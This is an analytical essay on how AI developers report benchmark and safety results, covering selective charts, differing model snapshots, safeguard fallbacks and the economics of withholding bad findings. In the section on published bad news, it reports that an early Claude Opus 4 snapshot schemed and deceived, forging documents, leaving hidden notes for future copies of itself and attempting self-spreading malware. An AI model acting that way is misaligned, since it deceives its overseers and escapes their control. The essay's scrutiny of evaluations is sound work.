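xAI, which drew the lopsided Grok 3 chart, has since used bold type against its own interest. The blog post Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* examined its August 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6 and found that seven of the ten scores in bold belonged to competitors. xAI had taken the best available published score for each rival.

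Brundage's explanation is plausible, because developers also make mistakes that hurt them. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* pointed to a chart in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, captioned "Dishonesty rate", on which the new model scored highest, at 80.0%. The chart's title and context suggest that it showed honesty instead. When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for problems with the card's charts, this was the first one it flagged. Carelessness is still a different fault from hype, but it is a weaker excuse when the error is this easy to check for.

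A company's corrections to its charts can also create a bias in its favour, even if every correction is right, because it is more likely to recheck a chart that makes its new model look bad than one that makes it look good. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach describes how Anthropic replaced a chart of BrowseComp scores against cost after launching Claude Sonnet 5. The original showed Sonnet 5 lagging behind Opus 4.8, while the new one has a wider cost axis and a more flattering curve. Anthropic explained in a changelog on the page that the first chart had used a simpler method than its standard one and had underestimated the model, which may be entirely true.

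A dated log at least lets readers look for such a pattern. In a log entry in the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it had replaced a chart of results on ARC-AGI-1's public test set with the scores the benchmark's makers had reported on a semi-private set. It also admitted that it had misdescribed which public tasks it had trained on.

### Questions to ask

Most of these problems yield to a specific question, and the answer usually allows a rough correction.

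| What the developer shows | What to ask | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | How many tasks counted, out of how many? | Work out the lowest and highest possible full scores, and see whether the lead survives |
| A score on part of a benchmark | How did the model do on the other parts? | Compare the averages |
| "Twice as good" or "a third fewer errors" | What are the two scores? | Subtract one from the other |
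| One model ahead of another | How many attempts did each get, and how did the tester choose the answer? | Compare single attempts with single attempts |
| A low attack success rate | Is it per attempt or per scenario, after how many attempts, and with which safeguards? | Use the rate that matches the attacker you expect |
| No successful attacks | How many scenarios did the testers try? | Divide three by that number for a rough upper limit |
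| A bar much taller than its neighbour | Where does the axis start? | Ignore the bars and read the numbers |
| Scores in bold | Who has no score in that row, and how large is the error? | Disregard wins smaller than the error |
| A revised chart | What did the old one show, and why did it change? | Check whether past corrections mostly favoured the developer |

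## Scores earned by a different version of the system

These corrections all assume the score came from the system customers can use. But one product name can cover several snapshots, and the developer can run each in a different harness, with more or less computing power, and with safeguards on or off. Any of these choices can change the score.

Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the results came from the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise. A result from an earlier snapshot, good or bad, may no longer hold. For example, Apollo Research's adverse finding on Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version.

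### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost. In the same sentence, it cited as evidence an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", according to the announcement that Willison reproduced. (ELO is a common name for the kind of rating LMArena publishes.) The rating was higher than GPT-4o's and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

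The experimental version was not the model that Meta released. Meta disclosed this only by calling it an "experimental chat version" and by saying in fine print that it was "optimized for conversationality". *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, a blog post, quotes the fine print. Readers couldn't tell from either phrase how much the two models differed. The difference most weakens the claim about cost, because LMArena's data later showed that the experimental version gave longer answers, which usually cost more to produce. Readers therefore couldn't simply compare its performance with the released model's cost.

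By April 7, several testers had reported that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than on other sites, even with the system prompt Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons visitors had voted on. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement Willison quoted on April 8, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a customized model. LMArena also promised to update its policy and to rank the released model, which ranked 32nd by April 12.

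The Decoder cautioned that the differences in score behind the fall from 2nd place to 32nd were often marginal. With LMArena's Style Control setting on, which tries to discount length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from 2nd to 5th. So either that version had other qualities that voters liked, or the setting removes only part of the effect of style.

The released Maverick did respectably on other tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group tracked when the model was released. The 1417 score therefore misled people mainly about how much they would like chatting with the model.

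Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Setup faults do happen, but they can't explain the gap on LMArena, because Meta had entered a customized model there. LMArena wrote that Meta's "interpretation of our policy" was not what it expected, which suggests the policy left some room for interpretation. The entry's full name also included the word "Experimental".

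Meta advertised the score of a model that developers could not download, and it had also privately tested 27 versions before the launch. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called the results "fake", which goes too far, since real visitors had voted for a real model. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, advertising such a score hurts developers who choose a model by its benchmarks and then can't get the abilities that those benchmarks measured.

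### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. It released o3 on April 16, 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) treated the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

ARC Prize had tested the December preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, which was tuned for chat and other products and offered less computing power for each question. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that the released model had not been directly trained on those puzzles.

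| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | about 25% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, lower setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher setting | 88% | 53% |

The settings in the two columns are not equivalent. The preview's higher setting used 172 times as much computing as its lower one, while the 53% comes from the released model's medium effort level. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against reporting that figure because the tasks it finished first tended to be easier. ARC Prize also added a notice to its original post about the preview, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, saying that OpenAI had released a different version.

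For FrontierMath, the cause is less certain because Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing power, or run it on an older set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290.

The different question sets are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If Epoch's 290 problems included the 180 older ones, the released model solved fewer problems on the full set than OpenAI had reported on part of it.

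Computing power and the harness are more plausible explanations. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) tenfold, to a million per problem, because models were reaching it more often. Epoch therefore probably allowed o3 about 100,000 tokens per problem, which may have lowered its score.

The December announcement also included a lower score. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, wrote that OpenAI's two results for o3 were at most 10% and at least 25%. Epoch did not know what the higher one meant, and Glazer was fairly sure the public could not reach it. Epoch's later result is close to the lower score, so the released model may have been no worse at mathematics than the preview under ordinary conditions. The 25% was probably a real result from a setup that customers never got. It was reasonable to quote it as a sign of what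 OpenAI could achieve, but not as the score of the o3 that people could buy.

OpenAI (2025) disclosed a similar difference in a footnote to the model's launch post. It warned that outsiders might not be able to reproduce its browsing scores exactly, because ChatGPT and the API used different search engines.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions for 250 and was to receive only the questions for the other 50. Epoch can test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

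Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement in December. It then disclosed the partnership but did not explain OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to the solutions until a later statement. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

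OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The 10% result is mild evidence that it kept its word, since a model that had memorized the solutions should have done much better on Epoch's test. Access to the problems can still help a developer in other ways, such as by letting it check which harness works best on them. Epoch was still finalizing the set of 50 when it published its clarification, so nobody could yet have used it to check the December score. Given all this, it was reasonable to give the 25% less weight than a score on a test whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

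A FrontierMath score also applies to only one version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

### Tests before and after safeguards

Whether the tested version had safeguards matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. A test run before safeguards such as refusal training and filters are added measures what the model could do if someone got past them, while a test run afterward measures how well they protect the public. A developer misleads readers if it quotes a low score from the later test as proof that its model knows little about chemical weapons, because an attacker who steals the model or bypasses its filters would still have access to that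 knowledge. Quoting a high score from the earlier test as a measure of what ordinary users can get is equally misleading.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper for the nonprofit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should publish safety test results from both before and after mitigations. They reviewed what developers had reported for seven systems and found both kinds of results only for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested Claude 3.5 only before mitigations, using versions that rarely refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only after them. Alibaba gave basic results after mitigations for Qwen-2.5. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1, and OpenAI had not yet published its results for Deep Research. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, but didn't make clear whether it had tested the model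 before or after mitigations.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small study to show why both kinds matter. They first gave four models chemistry questions relevant to weapons but too harmless to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
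| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous, while the second column alone doesn't show that o1 knows much more than Gemini 1.5 Pro and so would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to the models without mitigations, so the first column is a substitute for testing them in that state. They present the study as a proof of concept.

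These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and at least one developer has since changed its practice. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reports hacking tests of Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and separately reports attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break the safeguards.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of these filters lifted and is available only to approved partners. In its launch post, Anthropic put both in one table of benchmark scores. It said that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions and performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest.

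On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. Mythos 5, which few people can use, leads GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points, while Fable 5, which is on general sale, leads it by 0.9. Anthropic labels the two models clearly, but more than half of the rows in the system card's summary table have a score for Mythos 5 and none for Fable 5. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Fable 5 passes most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who bought it at launch should have expected performance closer to 40%.

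Outside evaluators had to decide whether Opus 4.8's answers should count towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted them, ranking Fable 5 first on its index with 64.9 points, and stated that the model had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. The article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from 2nd place to 94th. The difference on GPQA Diamond implies that Opus 4.8 had supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers.

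The higher GPQA score is a fair guide for customers of Anthropic's own apps, who get the fallback automatically. The lower score is relevant to customers who connect through the API and haven't switched the fallback on, because they get a refusal instead. Neither score is a good measure of how much science the underlying model knows. A developer that quotes the higher score should therefore call it the score of "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback".

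The rate of fallback also depends on the test. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, reports that Fable 5's filters were triggered on about 35% of them. Anthropic's figure of under 5% may well be right for everyday sessions, but it would badly understate how often Opus 4.8 contributed to that test. Anthropic can change the filters at any time, so even a carefully labelled score may go out of date.

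In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) again reported the share of output that came from other models, which was about 4% of output tokens in its test of Fable 5.1. By then it listed the original Fable 5 at 62 points instead of 64.9, presumably because it had changed the index.

### When an outside harness understates a model

Developers can fairly object that an outsider's harness sometimes understates a model's ability. Two days after Llama 4's launch, Artificial Analysis was marking some correct answers wrong because the models wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. Accepting that wording raised the index score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, from 36 to 43.

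OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) develops this objection into guidance for evaluators. OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to show:

| Claim | Appropriate harness |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build |
| One system is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set that the evaluator chose in advance |
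| A system's safeguards hold | The setup that produces the strongest credible attack |

A model's score can depend as much on its token budget as on the software around it. OpenAI cites AISI's hacking tests, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the results were only a lower bound on what the models could do. OpenAI wants evaluators to say so in such cases, and to report the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts with every result.

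This is good advice, though OpenAI has an interest in some of it. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, which is sensible because many customers use the models that way. It also suggests Codex CLI, the version that runs on a user's own computer, as a shared harness for comparing different developers' models. That suggestion is less obviously neutral, because OpenAI said in 2025 that it had designed Codex CLI to get the most out of models like its own o3. Anthropic instead labelled GPT-5.5's score "Codex CLI" and Gemini's "Gemini CLI" in its Terminal-Bench results, so readers can see that they are comparing whole systems and not just models.

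In its guidance, OpenAI advised anyone who compares systems under different optimized setups to label the comparison as one between systems. It also praised METR for retesting models after changing its tasks and software, so that a difference in scores reflects the models and not the test. Three months later, OpenAI did not fully follow its own advice when it compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from two harnesses in its launch post for Astra without mentioning that the harnesses differed. OpenAI wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own table.

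In tests of dangerous abilities, a weak harness can work in the developer's favour. A developer selling a coding model has every reason to complain if an outsider's software holds the model back, but much less reason to question the same software when it produces a reassuringly low score for hacking. A developer that quotes such a score as evidence of safety should state the token limit and whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

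## Adverse findings that developers leave unmentioned

Readers can compare a misleading score with the evaluator's report, but if a developer leaves out a bad result altogether, they may never learn that anyone ran the test. Economists have studied this kind of omission since the 1980s, mostly by asking when companies tell investors bad news, and their models help to show when withholding it benefits them.

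### When silence pays

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that withholding bad results shouldn't benefit those who do it. Suppose every developer has a test result for its model and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing, and the results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all the developers say nothing, readers can only assume that each model scored the average, 50. Any developer with a result above 50 then gains by publishing. Readers infer that the remaining results are between 0 and 50 and estimate them at 25, which gives every developer above 25 a reason to publish too. The next round lowers the estimate to 12.5, and the process continues until every result is published. Economists call this unravelling. Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The average of all results below any cut-off is lower than the cut-off, so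 a developer right at the cut-off always does better by publishing.

Companies do withhold bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold even facts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any news. Similarly, an AI developer that never ran a test can't prove that it didn't, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the idea and also found that companies disclose only part of what they know.

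The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the same spread of results. Let p be the chance that no result exists, and T the cut-off below which developers stay silent. The silent developers are then a mixture of the untested, whose models average 50, and the hiders, whose models average T/2. Readers who understand this will estimate a silent developer's model at

estimate = (50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)) / (p + (1 − p)(T/100))

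A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the estimate must equal T. Solving for T gives

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

| Chance that a result exists | Developers withhold results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If 50% of developers have a result, a developer that hides a score of 10 is treated as if its model had scored 41. An untested developer with an average model is treated the same way, so other companies' silence makes honest companies look worse. As outsiders become surer that tests took place, the score below which developers stay silent falls, but rather slowly. Even when 99% of developers have a result, the worst 9% of results stay hidden.

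Smith also covers a second explanation, that publishing has a downside for the developer. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, results below 20 stay hidden even when everyone knows that the tests took place. Publishing safety tests can have a real downside, because a detailed account of a successful attack helps the next attacker. That is a good reason to omit the method, but usually a poor reason to omit that the attack worked.

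### Where AI launches depart from the models

In both models, readers are suspicious of silence, but real people often aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would behave, so they had good reason to keep quiet.

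Developers can withhold more poor results when some readers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that a test took place. Half of readers assume that a silent developer's score is average, while the other half infer, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, that it is hiding a low one. A developer that cares about readers' average opinion will then withhold any score below 33, whereas it would withhold nothing if all readers were sceptical. People who buy AI models are probably more trusting than professional investors. They rarely find out later what a launch post omitted, so they have little chance to learn to be suspicious.

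Readers also have little idea which tests to expect. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about two outside evaluations per card on average, so a card that doesn't mention a particular evaluator looks normal. A large developer may have many more outside evaluations to choose from. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers in a single entry, including METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, and a reader would have trouble noticing if another were missing.

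*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in a contract can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review occurred. In the Grossman and Milgrom model, readers would assume the worst from that fact alone, but in practice it sounds reassuring to hear that an outside organisation reviewed an AI model.

The models also rank results on a single scale from bad to good, but a high score on a hacking test is good news to a security firm that wants to find flaws in its own software and bad news to a regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns this situation, in which a firm doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. A developer that faces both audiences may prefer to publish nothing on hacking, even though many of its customers would welcome the result.

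The models also leave out the evaluator, which may publish its own report. If it does, the developer's silence misleads only people who don't read that report, but that could be nearly everyone who reads the launch post.

Some developers have disclosed that a test took place but not its result. According to Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, Meta said in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking threats but didn't publish the results. Amazon did much the same with some red-teaming of its Nova models. Dye's explanation doesn't apply here, because readers knew that results existed. Either the companies thought publishing would hurt them, or they expected few readers to object to the omission.

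Chinese companies account for the largest set of models launched without safety disclosures in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story about the study. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

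These figures show how little the public knows, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies are hiding bad news, because outsiders can't tell whether a company tested privately or not at all. Many of the 857 releases may also be minor variants that no company would test separately, so the 3.6% figure probably makes the leading models look worse than they are. The timing is more informative, since 22 of the 31 results came out after launch, when many customers would already have chosen a model. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, showed that a firm may delay disclosure when investors don't know whether or when it learned something, and that bad news about the market can prompt it to disclose immediately. A late safety report could be a delay of this kind, or the testers may have needed more time.

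### What developers do about adverse findings

The broadest evidence on how developers treat outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

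The researchers then classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

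A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. This is a demanding definition, and it differs from asking whether the developer mentioned the finding:

| What the developer does | Does it mention the finding? | Does it count as a response? |
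|---|---|---|
| Prints the finding and releases the model unchanged | Yes | No |
| Fixes the problem without announcing it | No | No |
| Announces a fix and credits its own testers | No | No |
| Announces a proportionate fix and credits the evaluator | Yes | Yes |

The 86% can't be read as the share of findings that developers left unmentioned, because a company may have printed some of the 154 in full. Nor is it the share that developers ignored. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it because an announcement would draw attackers to older versions still in use, or because several people had reported the same flaw and the company saw no reason to credit one of them. The most recent findings were also only about three months old when the study came out.

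Still, unannounced fixes would have to be very common for the result to be reassuring. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 77 findings of significant risk would remain, or 43% of the 179. Casper and colleagues cautiously conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify, and their conclusion seems right. A headline such as "AI companies ignore 86% of safety findings" would quote their study selectively and use the wrong denominator, because most of the 1,120 findings were never candidates for a response.

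Policymakers did little better than developers at responding to adverse findings. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. If governments rarely act on adverse findings, developers have less reason to fear them or answer them.

Measuring omission directly would require checking whether each of the 211 findings appears in the developer's system card or launch post for the affected model or its successor. The fairest test would use findings published before the relevant document, since a developer can't cite a report that doesn't exist yet.

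### What three system cards left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three system cards much more closely, comparing those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently rated each card against every criterion, and then all three settled the disagreements. They then sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

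Every card had large gaps. OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google's met 5 of 19. The standard came out after all three cards, so no company could have followed it. It also wasn't neutral, because McCaslin had led the work on it. But Reed and colleagues had picked these cards because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' cards were probably worse.

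Many of the gaps look more like untidy reporting than concealment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results from some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests how well a model can help with laboratory problems. Google gave confidence intervals but left out how human experts had done, while the other two did the opposite.

Google's omission still mattered. Its model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see progress but couldn't tell whether the scores were alarming. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours Gemini. The result of the two-reader test is fairly clear here, because a reader who also saw the human scores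 would have learned that Gemini rivalled experts at tasks relevant to biological weapons, not just that it was better than its predecessor.

A worrying result can be missing from a developer's card even though nobody left it out, as happened with OpenAI's. OpenAI ran the virology test in a format with one correct choice per question, said so, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the card, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of hiding the nine-point gain, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might be too easy to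 separate the two models.

All three cards failed the same seven of the 23 criteria. None included a sample question, for instance, which made a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's card very hard to interpret. A score on it might reflect recall of textbook facts or the ability to plan a dangerous procedure. None of the companies stated concretely what result would have proved its safety conclusion wrong, either.

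### Whether the results support the safety claims

Stein-Perlman emphasized that last gap in a critique of the same generation of system cards, complaining that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong test results and declared their models safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. On this view, developers often include the adverse finding in the card but don't mention that it is adverse.

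OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It described the first as close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that o3 was only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It may have had good grounds for this, but a reader of the scores alone would more naturally conclude that o3 could already give such help.

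The critique also covers hacking tests on three simulated networks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on them than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but didn't give Opus 4's scores. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous ability.

Stein-Perlman's second charge was that the companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but it didn't explain why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman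 admitted cherry-picking these examples because outsiders couldn't see enough to do a systematic analysis, so they don't establish how often such large underestimates happen.

A footnote to the critique gives what may be its best example of an omission. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one biology test was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it used the test again, reported that the models were below the threshold, and didn't repeat the warning. Anyone who read only the newer card would have given that result more weight than Anthropic had recently thought it deserved.

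One reader replied to Stein-Perlman with a defence of the companies' high thresholds. The reader argued that the tests are short and self-contained, while real projects need long memory and continual learning, which the models of the time handled poorly. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. This is a reasonable explanation of why expert-level scores might not have alarmed OpenAI. But if the tests measure real ability so poorly, they can't show that a model is safe either. And if this was the companies' reasoning, they could have put it in the cards. The reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of openness about its reasoning was a problem.

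Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. The critique doesn't really answer that, but its main request doesn't depend on an answer. Stein-Perlman wanted each company to explain how it interprets its results and what would change its mind, which would take very little effort. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) similarly recommended that model cards explicitly link each evaluation to a specific risk and state its limitations.

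### When developers publish the bad news

Anthropic's card for Claude 4 also includes a very damaging outside finding. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach its goal. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

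Anthropic printed the advice and explained that the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem it said it had largely fixed before release. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were extreme. Both points are relevant, and neither was used to soften Apollo's conclusion. The main weakness is that readers had to rely on Anthropic's own testing for the claim that the released model was better. A developer can also publish a damning verdict more easily when it concerns a version that no customer will use rather than the one for sale.

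Even so, a developer that behaved as Dye's model predicts would have kept quiet about Apollo's findings, since few outsiders could have known of them. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they wait. Either motive could apply to Anthropic, which sells its models partly on their safety, or its staff may simply have thought people ought to know.

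More recently, OpenAI was also candid when it admitted in its card for GPT-5.6 that METR's measurement had failed. But OpenAI had less to gain from silence than Anthropic did, because METR had already published its full report.

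## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone could compare it with OpenAI's summary. Evaluators are not always free to publish, because many sign contracts that let the developer cut or block what they write.

The publication rights in those contracts broadly limit how far developers can misquote an evaluation. The simple argument for this rests on two premises that are both too strong. It assumes that people can expose a selective quotation only if the full finding is public, and that the finding becomes public only if the evaluator has the right to publish it.

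### Catching a misquotation without the full report

People have sometimes caught a misleading score without seeing a full report. Epoch AI retested o3 on FrontierMath, and users of Llama 4 Maverick compared its behaviour on different sites. Both checks were possible because the models were publicly available. Outsiders can't repeat a test of an early snapshot, a model without safeguards or a company's internal records, so in those cases they depend much more on the full report to catch a misleading score.

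According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

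Anthropic's public statement was accurate but left out how close the call was. METR could point this out because it had seen the private version and was free to write about it. One figure and a few lines were enough, so METR didn't need to publish the whole document.

A developer can also publish a finding that the evaluator has no right to publish. Anthropic, for instance, published Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. But readers who get outside findings only from the developer can't tell whether they are seeing all of them.

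### How much a right to publish is worth

Dye's model of corporate silence allows a rough estimate. Suppose again that results range evenly from 0 to 100, that 75% of developers have one, and that readers are properly suspicious of silence. Now suppose that whenever a developer withholds a result, there is a fixed chance q that the evaluator publishes it anyway. If p is the chance that no result exists, and a = (1 − p)(1 − q), developers withhold results below

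T = 100(√(p² + ap) − p) / a

| Chance that the evaluator publishes | Developers withhold results below | Share of results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 33% |
| 50% | 39 | 19% |
| 90% | 47 | 5% |

As evaluators become more likely to publish, developers withhold more results, because readers have less reason to assume that a developer's silence means a bad result. Even so, far fewer results stay hidden overall.

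These figures assume that reports are published at random, but a developer with a veto would block the worst results. In this model, an unlimited veto returns the hidden share to 33%, no matter how many harmless reports the evaluator publishes.
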